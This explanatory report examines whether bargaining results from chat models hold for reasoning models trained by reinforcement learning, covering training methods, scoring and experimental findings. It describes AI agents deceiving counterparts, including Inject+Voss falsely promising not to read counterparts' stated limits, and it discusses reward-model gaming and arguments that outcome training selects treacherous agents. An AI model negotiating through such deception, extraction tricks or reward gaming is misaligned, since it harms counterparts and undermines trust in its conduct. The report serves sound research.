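# Do bargaining results from chat models hold for reasoning agents trained by reinforcement learning?

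## How the two kinds of model are trained and how bargaining is scored

Large language models are programs that generate text one fragment at a time. Companies now connect them to tools such as payment systems and supplier databases, and let them act as agents that carry out whole tasks, including bargaining, for a person or a firm. The trade publication PYMNTS reported in *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) that agents were already negotiating supplier contracts and closing deals while companies were still deciding how much authority to give them. Shoppers use agents too, though more for buying than for bargaining. *Agentic AI* (Mousicos, 2026) takes the success of Meta's Muse agent as a sign that consumers want agents to make purchases for them. IBM's *What Is Agentic Commerce?* cites a 2026 survey in which 45% of consumers already used AI for some part of buying,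 such as reading reviews or hunting for discounts.

Predictions about how future agents will bargain rely on experiments with existing models, which quickly become outdated. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,000 negotiations among five models released in 2025 and warns that the results might not transfer to later generations. Training methods have also changed. Much of what researchers know about bargaining by language models comes from chat models, which were trained to imitate human text and then to give responses people approve of. Newer models are also trained extensively with rewards for getting a task right. Whether the older findings hold for these newer models depends first on what each kind of training rewards.

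### The training stages

Training starts with text prediction. The developer feeds the model a very large body of text, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the objective as the sum, over the whole text, of log P(next token | all the tokens before it). If a transcript of a price negotiation continues with "forty" and the model gave that word a probability of 0.2, the word adds log 0.2, or about −1.61, to the sum. A probability of 0.5 would add −0.69, which is a better score. The score doesn't depend on whether forty was a wise or fair offer. This stage produces a base model, which *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages, describes as having a great deal of knowledge but almost no ability to use it on command.

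Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The developer collects prompts paired with good answers, often from expert writers, and trains the model to give those answers a high probability. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relates the method to behaviour cloning, in which a system learns from demonstrations without any explicit reward. The model copies the conduct in its examples, so it would learn to bargain hard from transcripts of hard bargainers and to be courteous from those of a courteous help desk.

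Developers use preference tuning to teach qualities that have no single correct answer to copy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists safety, politeness and tone among these qualities. People compare answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation, an alternative that takes less computation, learns from such comparisons without reinforcement learning. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training an open model, includes a late preference-tuning stage that aims at concise, helpful and harmless final responses. A chat model is one trained mainly by imitation and preference tuning. If someone asks it to sell a used bicycle, it applies habits that earned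 readers' approval in training, where that approval seldom depended on the price obtained in a sale.

Outcome-based reinforcement learning scores a model's answers by checking results instead of having a judge rate them. The best documented case is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its first model, R1-Zero, worked on problems in mathematics, coding and logic, and a program compared each final answer with the known solution or ran the code against tests. A correct attempt earned 1 and any other attempt 0, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. A second reward of equal weight went to attempts that kept the reasoning inside marked tags, but the team did not constrain what the reasoning contained. It also skipped supervised fine-tuning because it hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover.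 During training, the model's accuracy on a competition mathematics test rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its written reasoning grew longer and began to include checks and second attempts. A reasoning model is one that has learned in this way to write out long reasoning before it answers.

### From rewards to changes in behaviour

The same training method works for negotiation because a price is as easy to check as the answer to an arithmetic problem. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) rewarded a buyer model according to the fraction of the possible gain it secured, and gave it zero reward when the talks failed. Suppose a model negotiates the same purchase four times under a similar rule and receives rewards of 0.8, 0.5, 0 and 0.

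DeepSeek's algorithm, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), turns those four numbers into instructions for changing the model. *APR* (2026) calls it the current mainstream method. It scores each attempt against the others in its group:

advantage = (reward of the attempt − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

The mean here is 0.325 and the standard deviation about 0.342, so the four advantages are roughly +1.39, +0.51, −0.95 and −0.95. Every token in an attempt then receives that attempt's advantage, as *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. The update makes the wording of the two successful attempts more probable, especially the first, and the wording of the two failures less probable. A clipping rule limits the step. If the developer sets the limit at 20%, raising a token's probability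 by more than a fifth in one update brings no further gain. Many versions also include a KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from its starting behaviour.

The reward does not depend on how the agent bargained. The attempt that scored 0.8 may have succeeded through patience, flattery or an invented rival offer, and the update makes the agent more likely to use whichever tactic it was again.

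A result's advantage also depends on the other results in its group. In the example, training encouraged a result with a reward of 0.5, but in a group with rewards of 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5, the same result has an advantage of about −1.73, so training suppresses it. As a model improves, training can therefore switch from encouraging an even split to suppressing it. When all four attempts end in deadlock, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no training signal, so one variant of GRPO that *APR* describes discards such groups.

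GRPO can only select from attempts the model produces. *What Broke & Why* calls reinforcement learning "a sculptor, not a source". A tactic that never appears in those attempts cannot earn a reward, so the search still starts from the habits left by imitation and preference tuning.

### What long tasks add

Unlike a mathematics problem, which has one answer and no other party, a negotiation in the simulator that Bergemann and colleagues built lasts up to ten rounds. At each turn, a model can take up to three actions, such as looking up market prices, sending a message or making an offer. It receives a single reward at the end. *ReMaRL* (2026) explains that, in general, GRPO with a single final reward gives every action in an attempt the same advantage. If a buyer makes a needless concession in round three and still finishes with a reward of 0.8, the update reinforces that concession along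 with the good moves. The mistake becomes detectable only over many attempts, because attempts without it tend to earn more.

Liu and colleagues formally treat the seller as part of the buyer's environment, like the compiler in a coding task: the model acts, receives a response, and eventually gets a score. The objective does not include the seller's own gain unless the developer adds it. An opponent may also respond differently from one attempt to the next, which Bergemann and colleagues list among the complications that mathematics and coding tasks lack. They trained their models against one fixed opponent to keep the training target stable. Liu and colleagues also blocked any sale below the seller's cost. The algorithm rewards a gain from the seller's mistake as much as an equal gain won by argument, so the buyer could otherwise have learned to exploit the seller's errors instead of learning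 to persuade.

These features matter more each year. According to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), developers and testers judged the leading models released in mid-2026 mainly on long tasks that involve using tools, often weighted by economic value, and much less on answers to single questions.

### Most current models have had both kinds of training

The published recipes mix the older training associated with chat models and the newer training associated with reasoning models. R1-Zero comes close to having only the newer kind, but its output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek alternated between methods for the full DeepSeek-R1. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) lays out the order: a first round of fine-tuning on examples, reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, more fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples that included ordinary writing,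 and a last round of reinforcement learning that added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek used those preference rewards only in the final 400 of that round's 1,700 steps because it had found that the model could learn to game the reward model if they ran for longer.

A model's label is also a poor guide to how it was trained. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes "Instruct" and "Thinking" versions of one model. Training for both ended with reinforcement learning on checkable results, but the Thinking version got harder problems. Training can also differ more than this, since *What Broke & Why* reports that developers often leave out preference tuning altogether when they build models for reasoning and agent work.

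The large American companies publish fewer details, but those details suggest a blend of training methods. OpenAI states in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that its reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, and describes alignment work that runs from choosing pretraining data to grading attempts. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic describes substantial further training towards the values in its constitution, a document on how its models should behave, and mentions crowd workers who select preferred responses. Anthropic uses the constitution at several stages of training, according to its announcement *Claude's new constitution*. Its researchers also report on the company's alignment blog that the good effects of training on documents about the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning.

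Chat models and reasoning models therefore differ only in degree, and a difference in how two named models bargain rarely has a single cause. Some experiments avoid part of this problem by switching one model's written reasoning on or off, as Liu and colleagues did with GPT-5.4. Because the training stays constant, this cleanly tests the effect of reasoning during bargaining, but not the effect of the training.

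### Scoring a negotiation

A seller's reservation price is the lowest price they will accept, and a buyer's is the highest they will pay. Normally each side knows only its own. The surplus is the gap between the two, so if the seller will accept no less than $1.00 for an item and the buyer will pay no more than $2.00, the surplus is $1.00. If they settle at $1.70, the seller gains 70 cents and the buyer 30 cents, which makes their surplus shares 70% and 30%. The deal rate is the fraction of negotiations that end in agreement.

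Surplus share and deal rate are each hard to interpret alone. Researchers usually calculate surplus share only for completed deals, so a bargainer who accepts only very favorable terms scores well even if it closes few deals. A seller who keeps 70% of the surplus but closes 60% of its negotiations takes 42% of the surplus on offer, while one who keeps 50% and closes 95% takes 47.5%. Bergemann and colleagues rank models by this product of surplus share and deal rate. Liu and colleagues report average reward, deal rate and share per deal, and separately count how often a buyer offers more than its budget.

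A high deal rate can be a sign of bad bargaining. If the buyer's limit were $0.80, no price would suit both sides and the right result would be no deal. Bergemann and colleagues built about 35% of their scenarios this way, to see whether models would walk away or accept a loss to reach agreement. A deal rate somewhat below 100% doesn't prove bad bargaining, because some failures are unavoidable even when a deal is possible. A 1983 theorem by Myerson and Satterthwaite implies that, when limits are private, no trading procedure can secure every worthwhile deal if it must also leave people free to stay out, give them no reason to misstate their limits, and run without outside subsidy.

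Economists often use the Nash bargaining solution as a benchmark for dividing the surplus. John Nash proposed in 1950 that reasonable parties would settle where the product of their gains is largest. Here that product is (price − 1.00) × (2.00 − price), which peaks at 0.25 when the price is $1.50 and falls to 0.21 at $1.70. When the two sides are in the same position, the solution divides the surplus equally. Outside alternatives can change the solution. If the seller had a firm offer of $1.40 from someone else, $1.40 would become the seller's effective limit and the Nash price would be $1.70. A result that looks lopsided can therefore be an even split once a better alternative is counted, so a surplus share can mislead if the limits used to calculate it leave out such alternatives.

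Researchers also record how the two sides reached a price. An anchor is an opening offer that pulls the final price towards itself. Bergemann and colleagues measure a seller's opening offer as a multiple of its limit, so a first demand of $3.00 in the example scores 3. They measure a concession as the share of the gap between a side's current offer and its limit that the side gives up in one round. A seller who drops from $3.00 to $2.20 gives up 80 cents of a possible $2.00, or 40%. These measures require clear offers, and in free conversation it is often unclear whether "I was thinking of about $2" is an offer. Both teams therefore had the models submit prices through a formal channel separate from the conversation.

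### Four games that isolate motives

Much of the evidence on fairness and cooperation comes from simpler games, which economists first used on people.

- In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money with another, who has no say. Anything given away is a pure cost to the giver.
- In the ultimatum game, the second player can refuse the proposed division, and then neither gets anything.
- In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. With typical payoffs, both get $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $5 and the other player nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither defects.
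- In a public goods game, each member of a group decides how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally. If four people start with $10 and the pot doubles, everyone ends with $20 when all give everything and with $10 when nobody gives, but each dollar returns only 50 cents to the person who gave it.

Some versions repeat the game or let players pay to punish one another, and then a selfish player may have good reason to cooperate.

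### Exploitative, payoff-driven and skilled

Studies of bargaining models often run together three descriptions that can come apart.

A payoff-driven agent, which some authors call "consequentialist", chooses by the results it expects for itself and gives no independent weight to norms of fairness. It keeps everything in the dictator game, where the other player cannot refuse, but may offer nearly half in the ultimatum game if it expects the other player to reject a smaller offer. It may also cooperate for many rounds of a repeated prisoner's dilemma because cooperation raises its own payoff. Comparing one player's conduct in the dictator and ultimatum games therefore shows more than either game alone, because a player that is generous only when the other can refuse is not motivated by fairness.

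Skill is the ability to reach whatever goal the agent has, including one set by someone else. A skilled negotiator keeps to its limit under pressure, reaches a deal when one is possible and walks away otherwise. Bergemann and colleagues told their models to maximise their own gain and gave them advice on anchoring and concessions, so a high surplus share in their tournament is evidence of skill at following that instruction. It is weak evidence of what the same model would do if its user had asked for a fair price or had not mentioned one. A buyer that cares only about its payoff can also lack skill, for example by misjudging the seller and overpaying.

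An exploitative agent gains at the other side's expense by using its cooperation, trust or ignorance. Examples are defecting against a partner who has promised to cooperate and has so far done so, and telling the buyer in the $1.70 sale that someone else has offered $1.90 when nobody has. In price bargaining the boundary is hard to draw, because everyone who haggles benefits from the other side not knowing their limit. If all such gains counted, every good result would be exploitation. False statements that the other party relied on are a more useful sign than the price, and so is a deal that leaves the counterpart worse off than no deal. Bergemann and colleagues track the second sign by counting how often each model's opponents break their own limits, though this count can include weak opponents who did so unprompted. A surplus share of 70% is compatible with all three descriptions, and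 also with a seller who opened high, told the truth and met a buyer in a hurry.

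## What was found when chat models bargained

Much of the early research on bargaining by language models used chat models that are now out of date. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (February 2024) introduced NegotiationArena, a framework for testing models in bargaining games, and found that GPT-4 was a better negotiator overall than GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Claude 2.1. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 matched or outperformed business students who had spent a semester learning to negotiate.

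Newer models are more skilled, but they may still have the older models' habits. Research on chat models points to five findings:

1. Chat models divide the surplus nearly evenly, and sometimes give away more than half.
2. They concede early for the sake of agreement.
3. They sometimes breach their own price limit.
4. The opening offer exerts a strong pull on the final price.
5. Friendly agents do better than hostile ones.

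### Near-even and generous splits

In the ultimatum game, human proposers offer around 40% of the money on average, and responders often reject offers below 20% (research reviewed in Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026, *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*). If both players cared only about money, the proposer would offer the smallest possible amount and the responder would accept it.

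Language models bargained inconsistently in a study summarised by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago. They played for stakes from $10 to $10,000, against people and other models. Sometimes a model kept nearly everything, sometimes it divided the money much as people do, and sometimes it gave away considerably more than half. The same model could be generous in one situation and selfish in another. The models typically offered more to people than to other models, and kept a larger share when the stakes were higher. They often offered more than was needed for the responder to accept. Avoiding rejection is a poor explanation for offers above half, since responders rarely have reason to refuse an equal split. The institute suggests that training for helpfulness and politeness went too far, but the experiment did not vary the training, so it could not test this explanation.

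Polachek and colleagues gave ten models the ultimatum game and the dictator game. They took their instructions from a 2011 experiment with 916 people in villages in northeast India, which used stakes of 20 to 20,000 rupees, and added a stake of 200,000. Each model answered 150 times in each of 20 conditions. A proposer who thinks about rejection should offer at least as much in the ultimatum game as in the dictator game, and people usually offer more. Only five of the ten models did so consistently.

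The older chat models did worst on this test. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave more in the dictator game, where generosity earns the giver nothing, than in the ultimatum game. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the expected pattern except at the highest stake, where it gave about 16% as dictator and offered 10% in the ultimatum game. A fixed norm of fairness would lead to the same division in both games, so giving more to someone who cannot refuse fits neither fairness nor payoff-driven choice very well. These models may simply have reacted to the wording of each game without working out what they would lose if an offer were rejected.

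Four of the ten models consistently offered more than the villagers, two consistently offered less, and four offered more at some stakes and less at others. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a chat model, offered much less than people did, and it was the only model whose offers fell steadily as the stakes rose. The Chicago study, by contrast, found that models in general became more selfish at higher stakes. Adding one sentence that asked for human-like decisions raised the offers of seven models, so the average offer in one of these experiments depends partly on how the researcher phrased the request.

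The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, almost always gave nothing as dictator. In the ultimatum game its most common offer was one rupee, though it often offered more, and in its written reasoning it weighed how little it could offer without being refused. This is close to the payoff-driven pattern. Three other models from 2025 (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1) also offered more in the ultimatum game than as dictator, but two did not. One of those two was Kimi K1.5, which its developer had trained by reinforcement learning to reason, so such training does not guarantee strategic offers.

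Price haggling produced more regular splits. In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) had two copies of Gemini 1.0 Ultra play buyer and seller, gave each only its own price limit, and told both to be "strategic, aggressive, patient, and completely rational". The average price was still close to the midpoint between the two limits. Prices typically deviated from it by about 8.7% of the surplus, which would mean a split of roughly 59 to 41.

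An even split of this kind does not have to come from fairness. In a standard model of bargaining that Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, two self-interested players alternate offers, and each round of delay shrinks the value of a deal. If δ is the fraction of that value a player retains after one round, the player who makes the first offer receives

share = (1 − δ of the other player) ÷ (1 − δ of the first player × δ of the other player)

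When both retain 90%, the first player gets 0.1 ÷ 0.19, or about 53%, so two patient, purely selfish bargainers split the surplus almost equally. If the other player is less patient and retains 80%, the first player's share rises to about 71%. A model trained to maximise its own gain might therefore keep agreeing to prices near the middle against an opponent like itself, while its offers in the dictator game fall to zero.

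Deng and colleagues tested this theory by telling each agent the other's limit and then changing the seller's cost. The seller's share of the surplus stayed roughly constant, as the formula predicts, but it would also have done so if the agents simply split the difference. The seller, who moved first, also gained an advantage, which is better evidence of strategy. Agents described as busy reached different prices, but their prompt told them to close quickly even at a slightly worse price, so they may only have been following instructions.

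### Early concessions for the sake of agreement

A model can earn a decent total and still concede too easily. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, using a game in which three players trade coloured chips. Each player starts with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has a private value, between 10 cents and $1, for each of the other colours. If one player values blue chips at 20 cents and another values them at 90 cents, both can gain when the second player buys blue chips from the first with green ones. The players make nine proposals in all, and nobody has to accept any of them.

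The team recruited 216 people to play, then reran their games from the same starting positions with groups of GPT-4o agents, groups of Gemini 1.5 Pro agents and groups of Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent is a program that tracks the probability of each possible set of private values and proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself. It learns from refusals. For example, if a player refuses to trade a green chip for a blue one, the program rules out every value above 50 cents for that player's blue chips.

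The results for the version with three colours were as follows. The last two columns cover accepted proposals only.

| Players | Share of the largest possible group gain | Chips offered per chip requested | Proposer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59% | 1.04 | $1.21 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 1.77 | $0.44 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 1.39 | $0.33 |
| Bayesian agents | 80% | 0.94 | $3.17 |

GPT-4o groups did about as well overall as groups of people, but they traded differently. People tended to ask for as many chips as they offered. GPT-4o proposed trades that gave the other side a good deal and itself very little, and the other GPT-4o agents readily accepted. The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they gave and were often refused, yet they ended with the most. GPT-4o agents also often agreed early to trades that committed chips they would have needed for a better trade later,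 a loss that the average gain does not capture.

Every group contained only one kind of player, so whatever one GPT-4o agent conceded went to another, and the group's total did not show the concession. In a mixed group, the gains would probably have gone to the tougher players. Qian and colleagues expect opponents to exploit agents that make such concessions, but they did not run mixed games. People also saw on screen what each proposal would be worth to them, while models making proposals had to calculate this themselves, so some of GPT-4o's apparent generosity may have come from arithmetic errors.

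The team also tried o4-mini, a reasoning model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can reason before it answers. About 90% of these models' proposals exchanged one chip for one chip and gained the proposer almost nothing. The models rarely proposed either losing or valuable trades, and their groups earned less than people or GPT-4o did. Both models are small and struggled to propose valid trades reliably, so the comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of size.

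The Gemini 1.0 Ultra agents in the haggling experiment also seemed to agree easily, trading in about 92% of cases. Deng and colleagues compare this with a ceiling of about 74% in related theoretical models where each side has only partial information about the other. In those models, some deals fail because bargainers with private limits hold out for better terms, so the higher rate may mean that the agents held out less than strategic bargainers would. However, the theoretical models do not match the experiment's game exactly, and closing worthwhile deals is also a sign of competence.

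### Breaches of the model's own limit

An agent that concedes within its limit gives up part of the surplus, but if it concedes beyond that limit, it ends up worse off than with no deal. Conceding that far is a failure of skill, whatever the agent's attitude to fairness.

Deng and colleagues saw this in early versions of their experiment. The agents tended to compromise on the lowest or highest price they had been given, and sometimes treated it as a target. Breaches became very rare after the team rewrote the prompt to stress that the limit was absolute and that an agent should end the conversation before accepting a price even slightly beyond it. The agents could evidently respect a limit, but they treated it as negotiable when the instruction was plain.

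Qian and colleagues told their models never to propose a trade that would lose them money, but this rule did not always help. In the simplest version of the chip game, with two colours, Gemini 1.5 Pro lost an average of 31 cents per accepted proposal, while GPT-4o gained 15 cents and people gained 61 cents. Gemini gained money on average in the versions with more colours, so its losses did not simply grow with complexity. The models' lack of the calculation matters here too, because an agent that misjudges a trade can break its limit without trying to please the other side.

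A published conversation from a large competition between agents contains a breach that looks more like persuasion. In Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues' *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), a buyer running on the chat model GPT-4o-mini could get a similar chair from a local shop for $120, and mentioned that chair in its first message. The seller, who was warm and complimentary, had opened at $150, and the buyer eventually paid $126 for the chair and a small cushion. Unless the cushion was worth at least $6, the buyer would have done better at the shop. We cannot tell from one conversation how often this happened.

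### The pull of the opening offer

The same competition produced some examples of anchoring. In every chair negotiation, the seller could get $40 from a shop and the buyer could pay $120 there, so the midpoint was $80. A seller who opened at $100 sold for $80, while one who opened at $150 sold for $126. In another conversation, the buyer opened at $80 and the final price was $100.

These prices are consistent with the first price named having a strong influence on the final one, but the agents also had different instructions. A high opening price worked only if the seller then lowered it. Another seller asked for $150, went no lower than $140 and lost the sale. A fourth demanded $200 throughout and also failed to sell.

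By contrast, Deng and colleagues found no strong advantage for the seller in their haggling experiment with Gemini 1.0 Ultra when neither side knew the other's limit, even though the seller always made the first offer. In one example, the seller had a cost of $1,000 and opened at $2,000, nearly twice the buyer's limit of $1,100. The buyer rejected the price and later countered with $1,000. A buyer can answer an extreme opening with an extreme offer of its own, which may explain why the seller's first offer didn't move average prices clearly in sellers' favour.

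Neither experiment isolates the effect of anchoring. To do that, a study would have to change only the opening offer and keep both agents and both limits the same. Of the five findings, this one has the weakest support from these two studies. If later work doesn't find anchoring in reasoning models, that would not by itself prove that training had removed it.

### Friendliness and agreement

The largest body of evidence on friendliness comes from a competition that Vaccaro and colleagues ran in early 2025 and published in *PNAS* in 2026. Participants wrote instructions for agents, which then met in 180,098 negotiations. In a preliminary round, 254 agents haggled over a used table. In the final, 197 agents bargained over a chair, a rental contract and a job contract. Every agent met every other agent, so no one could win by being matched with weaker opponents.

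All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small chat model from 2024 that the organisers chose because it was fast and cheap and followed instructions faithfully. They also told each agent to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation and to rely only on its participant's advice. The experiment could therefore compare instructions but not models.

To measure style, the team had GPT-4.5 rate each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (firmness in pursuing one's own interests). It scored the two separately, so an agent could score high on both. One researcher also rated a fifth of the instructions by hand, and those ratings agreed well with GPT-4.5's.

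Warm agents reached more deals in all four negotiations, and their overall gains came from this rather than from better terms. In the table sale, when dominance was equal, an agent rated 50 points warmer had more than twice the odds of reaching a deal. It earned about $6 more per negotiation, with failures counted as zero, but about $6 less in each deal it completed. The rental and job contracts showed the same pattern. In the chair sale, warmth had no clear effect on the price of completed deals. Dominance raised the seller's or buyer's gain in the chair sale but not in the table sale.

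Warmth and dominance together explain only about 1% or less of the variation in what agents earned across negotiations. Participants chose their own instructions, so the warm ones may also have been better in other ways.

The best known failure was an agent called The Art of the Deal, which was instructed to lie, threaten and attack, and told that "only winning" mattered. Other agents routinely walked away from it, according to a GlobeNewswire (2026) release about the study, so its toughness gained it little. In a published conversation over the chair, the buyer, whose alternative was the $120 chair at the shop, offered $100, then $125, and then went back down to $120. The Art of the Deal called this laughable and held out for $140, although it could get only $40 elsewhere and had already told the buyer so. The buyer left, and the seller lost the $80 it would have gained by accepting $120.

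A buyer who cared only about money would also have left, because the shop charged less than $140. The seller failed because it misjudged the buyer's alternative, and politeness at $140 should not have saved the sale. Rudeness may have mattered in other conversations, where the counterpart left even though an acceptable price was available. Deals failed in 32% of the chair negotiations, even though each had $80 to divide. That rate also shows how far instructions could override a chat model's readiness to agree.

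Some effective agents were much less friendly than the headline finding suggests. Therapist 2.0, the warm seller that got $126 for the chair, scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance. It was instructed to build rapport and then use whatever it learned to get every possible gain. Another agent, Inject+Voss, asked its counterparts to list their next offers and their final one, and falsely assured them that it would not see the answer. It ranked second for value claimed and in the bottom 12% for how counterparts rated the experience. It succeeded by exploiting the other side's willingness to follow instructions.

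NegoMate, the agent that did best overall, prepared at length before each negotiation, setting out its goals, walkaway point and plan for concessions. It was GPT-4o-mini with instructions to write out its reasoning, and no one had trained it to bargain by reinforcement learning. Its results show that planning can help a chat model, both in overall performance and in its counterparts' ratings, where NegoMate came second of all the agents.

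In NegotiationArena in 2024, by contrast, a model that pretended to be desperate or acted aggressively won substantially more often against another model. This is compatible with the competition's result if aggressive models win a larger share in the deals they complete but complete fewer deals. Jared Curhan, one of the competition's organisers, told MIT Sloan that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and cannot walk away (Walsh, *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*). It may also matter less when the counterpart is indifferent to tone. Every counterpart in the competition was the same chat model, GPT-4o-mini, so the benefit of warmth depends on how that model responds to warmth as well as on how it expresses it.

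### Where the habits come from

Chat models could have learned to compromise from the human text they imitate, or from people who rewarded agreeable answers. Polachek and colleagues suspect that the models learned it from the text, which they think often emphasises fairness. Qian and colleagues point to fine-tuning on cooperative conversations, a lack of feedback on results and a learned aversion to unequal outcomes. Neither team compared a model before and after it was tuned.

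Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, made that comparison for a related ability, predicting what people will do. They assembled 120 pairs from 23 model families, matching each base model with a tuned version from the same developer. The tuned versions had typically gone through both supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. Each model predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made while playing against language models. Some games involved dividing money, judging a seller's claims or haggling over a price, and others were repeated matrix games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

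The researchers gave each model the rules and history of a game up to the person's decision, then calculated its prediction from the probability of each possible next word rather than from a written answer. If "accept" had a probability of 0.45 and "reject" 0.30, the predicted chance of acceptance was 0.45 ÷ 0.75, or 60%. The researchers measured how closely these predictions tracked people's choices, and excluded comparisons in which a model put too little probability on the available choices or both models predicted badly.

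The base model predicted better in 213 of the 235 remaining comparisons, including 75 of 79 in the game of dividing money and 25 of 26 in price negotiation. The prompt's format did not explain the gap, since base models still won about five times as often when both versions received identical text. Asking for a prediction of what a human would do, or describing the player as selfish, did not help either.

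The result reversed when there were no earlier rounds. In one-shot games, where two players each choose once between two options, tuned models were the better predictors about four times as often as base models. They were also the better predictors about twice as often on choices between lotteries, and they predicted better in the first round of the longer games. In the one-shot games, their predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which neither player could gain by switching alone. People's choices in these games also tend to follow the equilibrium, so it is a fairly good guess there, but it is a worse one after several rounds. Someone who has received two insulting offers may refuse a third that would leave them better off, and base models were better at anticipating that kind of retaliation.

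Tuning for approval had thus already moved models away from human bargaining, at least in their expectations of it. Chat models were therefore not faithful copies of human negotiators even before any later reinforcement learning. The comparison cannot show how much of this shift came from preference tuning and how much from the supervised fine-tuning that usually comes before it.

Predicting human choices is also different from playing. A model that expects a person to reject 20% of the money can use that prediction to offer 25%, or ignore it and offer half. The moves of an agent that always played the equilibrium would poorly predict the choices of people who don't. Shapira and colleagues tested only prediction. In their one-shot games, tuning moved predictions towards the self-interested answers of game theory, whereas several tuned models in the ultimatum studies gave money away. This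 complicates the idea that tuning makes models generous. To find out whether tuning causes the generosity, researchers would need to have base models and their tuned versions make the offers themselves.

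## The argument that a change of training breaks extrapolation

Whatever made chat models generous, their record helps to predict newer models only if the newer training leaves their habits in place. One argument holds that it will not:

1. A chat model's bargaining habits come from human text and from the approval of the people who rated its answers.
2. Outcome-based reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns reward. Human habits matter only as the place where the search begins.
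3. With enough of this training, the behaviour that reward selected outweighs the behaviour that the model inherited.
4. Results from chat models therefore do not predict how later systems will bargain.

### Who makes the argument

The parts of this argument come from a wider debate about what happens when AI systems learn more from results and less from people. Nobody seems to have put them together into an argument about bargaining.

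Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that changing how agents are rewarded will improve their performance. A human rater usually judges an action before anyone knows its consequences, so an agent trained on ratings cannot discover strategies that raters undervalue. They propose rewards measured in the world instead, such as profit, sales and income. As a precedent they cite AlphaProof, a mathematics system that started from about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated 100 million more by trial and error. In a negotiation, a rater might mark down a low opening offer as rude even if it led to a better deal, while a reward for profit would reinforce it. Silver and Sutton suggest a reward that combines several measurements according to the user's goal and adjusts to the user's satisfaction, rather than one that relies on a single measurement.

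The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes is more worried. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he argues that a model trained to predict text learns directly to write as people do, so it picks up human decency along with human skill. Preference tuning then removes much of the incoherent and hostile output. But raters can't distinguish an agent that is reliably kind from one that is kind only until betrayal benefits it, so they reward both equally. Outcome-based training selects for success "by any means necessary", and Byrnes expects it to increase the proportion of treacherous agents. He bases this partly on theory and partly on users' reports that recent reasoning models lie and cheat more than their predecessors.

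Byrnes does not think that current models have reached that point. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) states that language models still get their abilities almost entirely from imitation, and its strongest predictions are about future systems that go far beyond human data. On this view, the selected habits would eventually dominate, but today's reasoning models would still bargain much like the people they imitate.

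### What reward does to a habit

Training with a KL penalty has an exact solution, which shows what "enough" training means. The developer looks for the model that maximises

expected reward − β × KL(new behaviour, starting behaviour)

The KL term is the average of log(new probability ÷ old probability) over the answers the new model gives, and β sets how much the model pays for moving away from its starting point. As Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, the best possible model then follows this rule:

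new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

The symbol ∝ means that the results still need rescaling so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a model is the proposer in an ultimatum game. It offers the responder 50% of the money with probability 0.70, 40% with probability 0.25, and 20% with probability 0.05. The responder always accepts 50%, accepts 40% with probability 0.95, and accepts 20% with probability 0.5. The proposer keeps the rest if the responder accepts, so its expected share of the total is 0.50 if it offers 50%, 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57 if it offers 40%, and 0.80 × 0.5 = 0.40 if it offers 20%.

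With β at 0.2, the factor for an even split is exp(0.50 ÷ 0.2), or about 12.2, and multiplying it by 0.70 gives 8.5. The same steps give 4.3 and 0.4 for the other two offers. Dividing each of the three results by their sum gives new probabilities of 0.65, 0.33 and 0.03. The table shows the same calculation with a smaller β, and with a responder who accepts everything.

| Responder in training | β | Offers 50% | Offers 40% | Offers 20% |
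|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Sometimes refuses | 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
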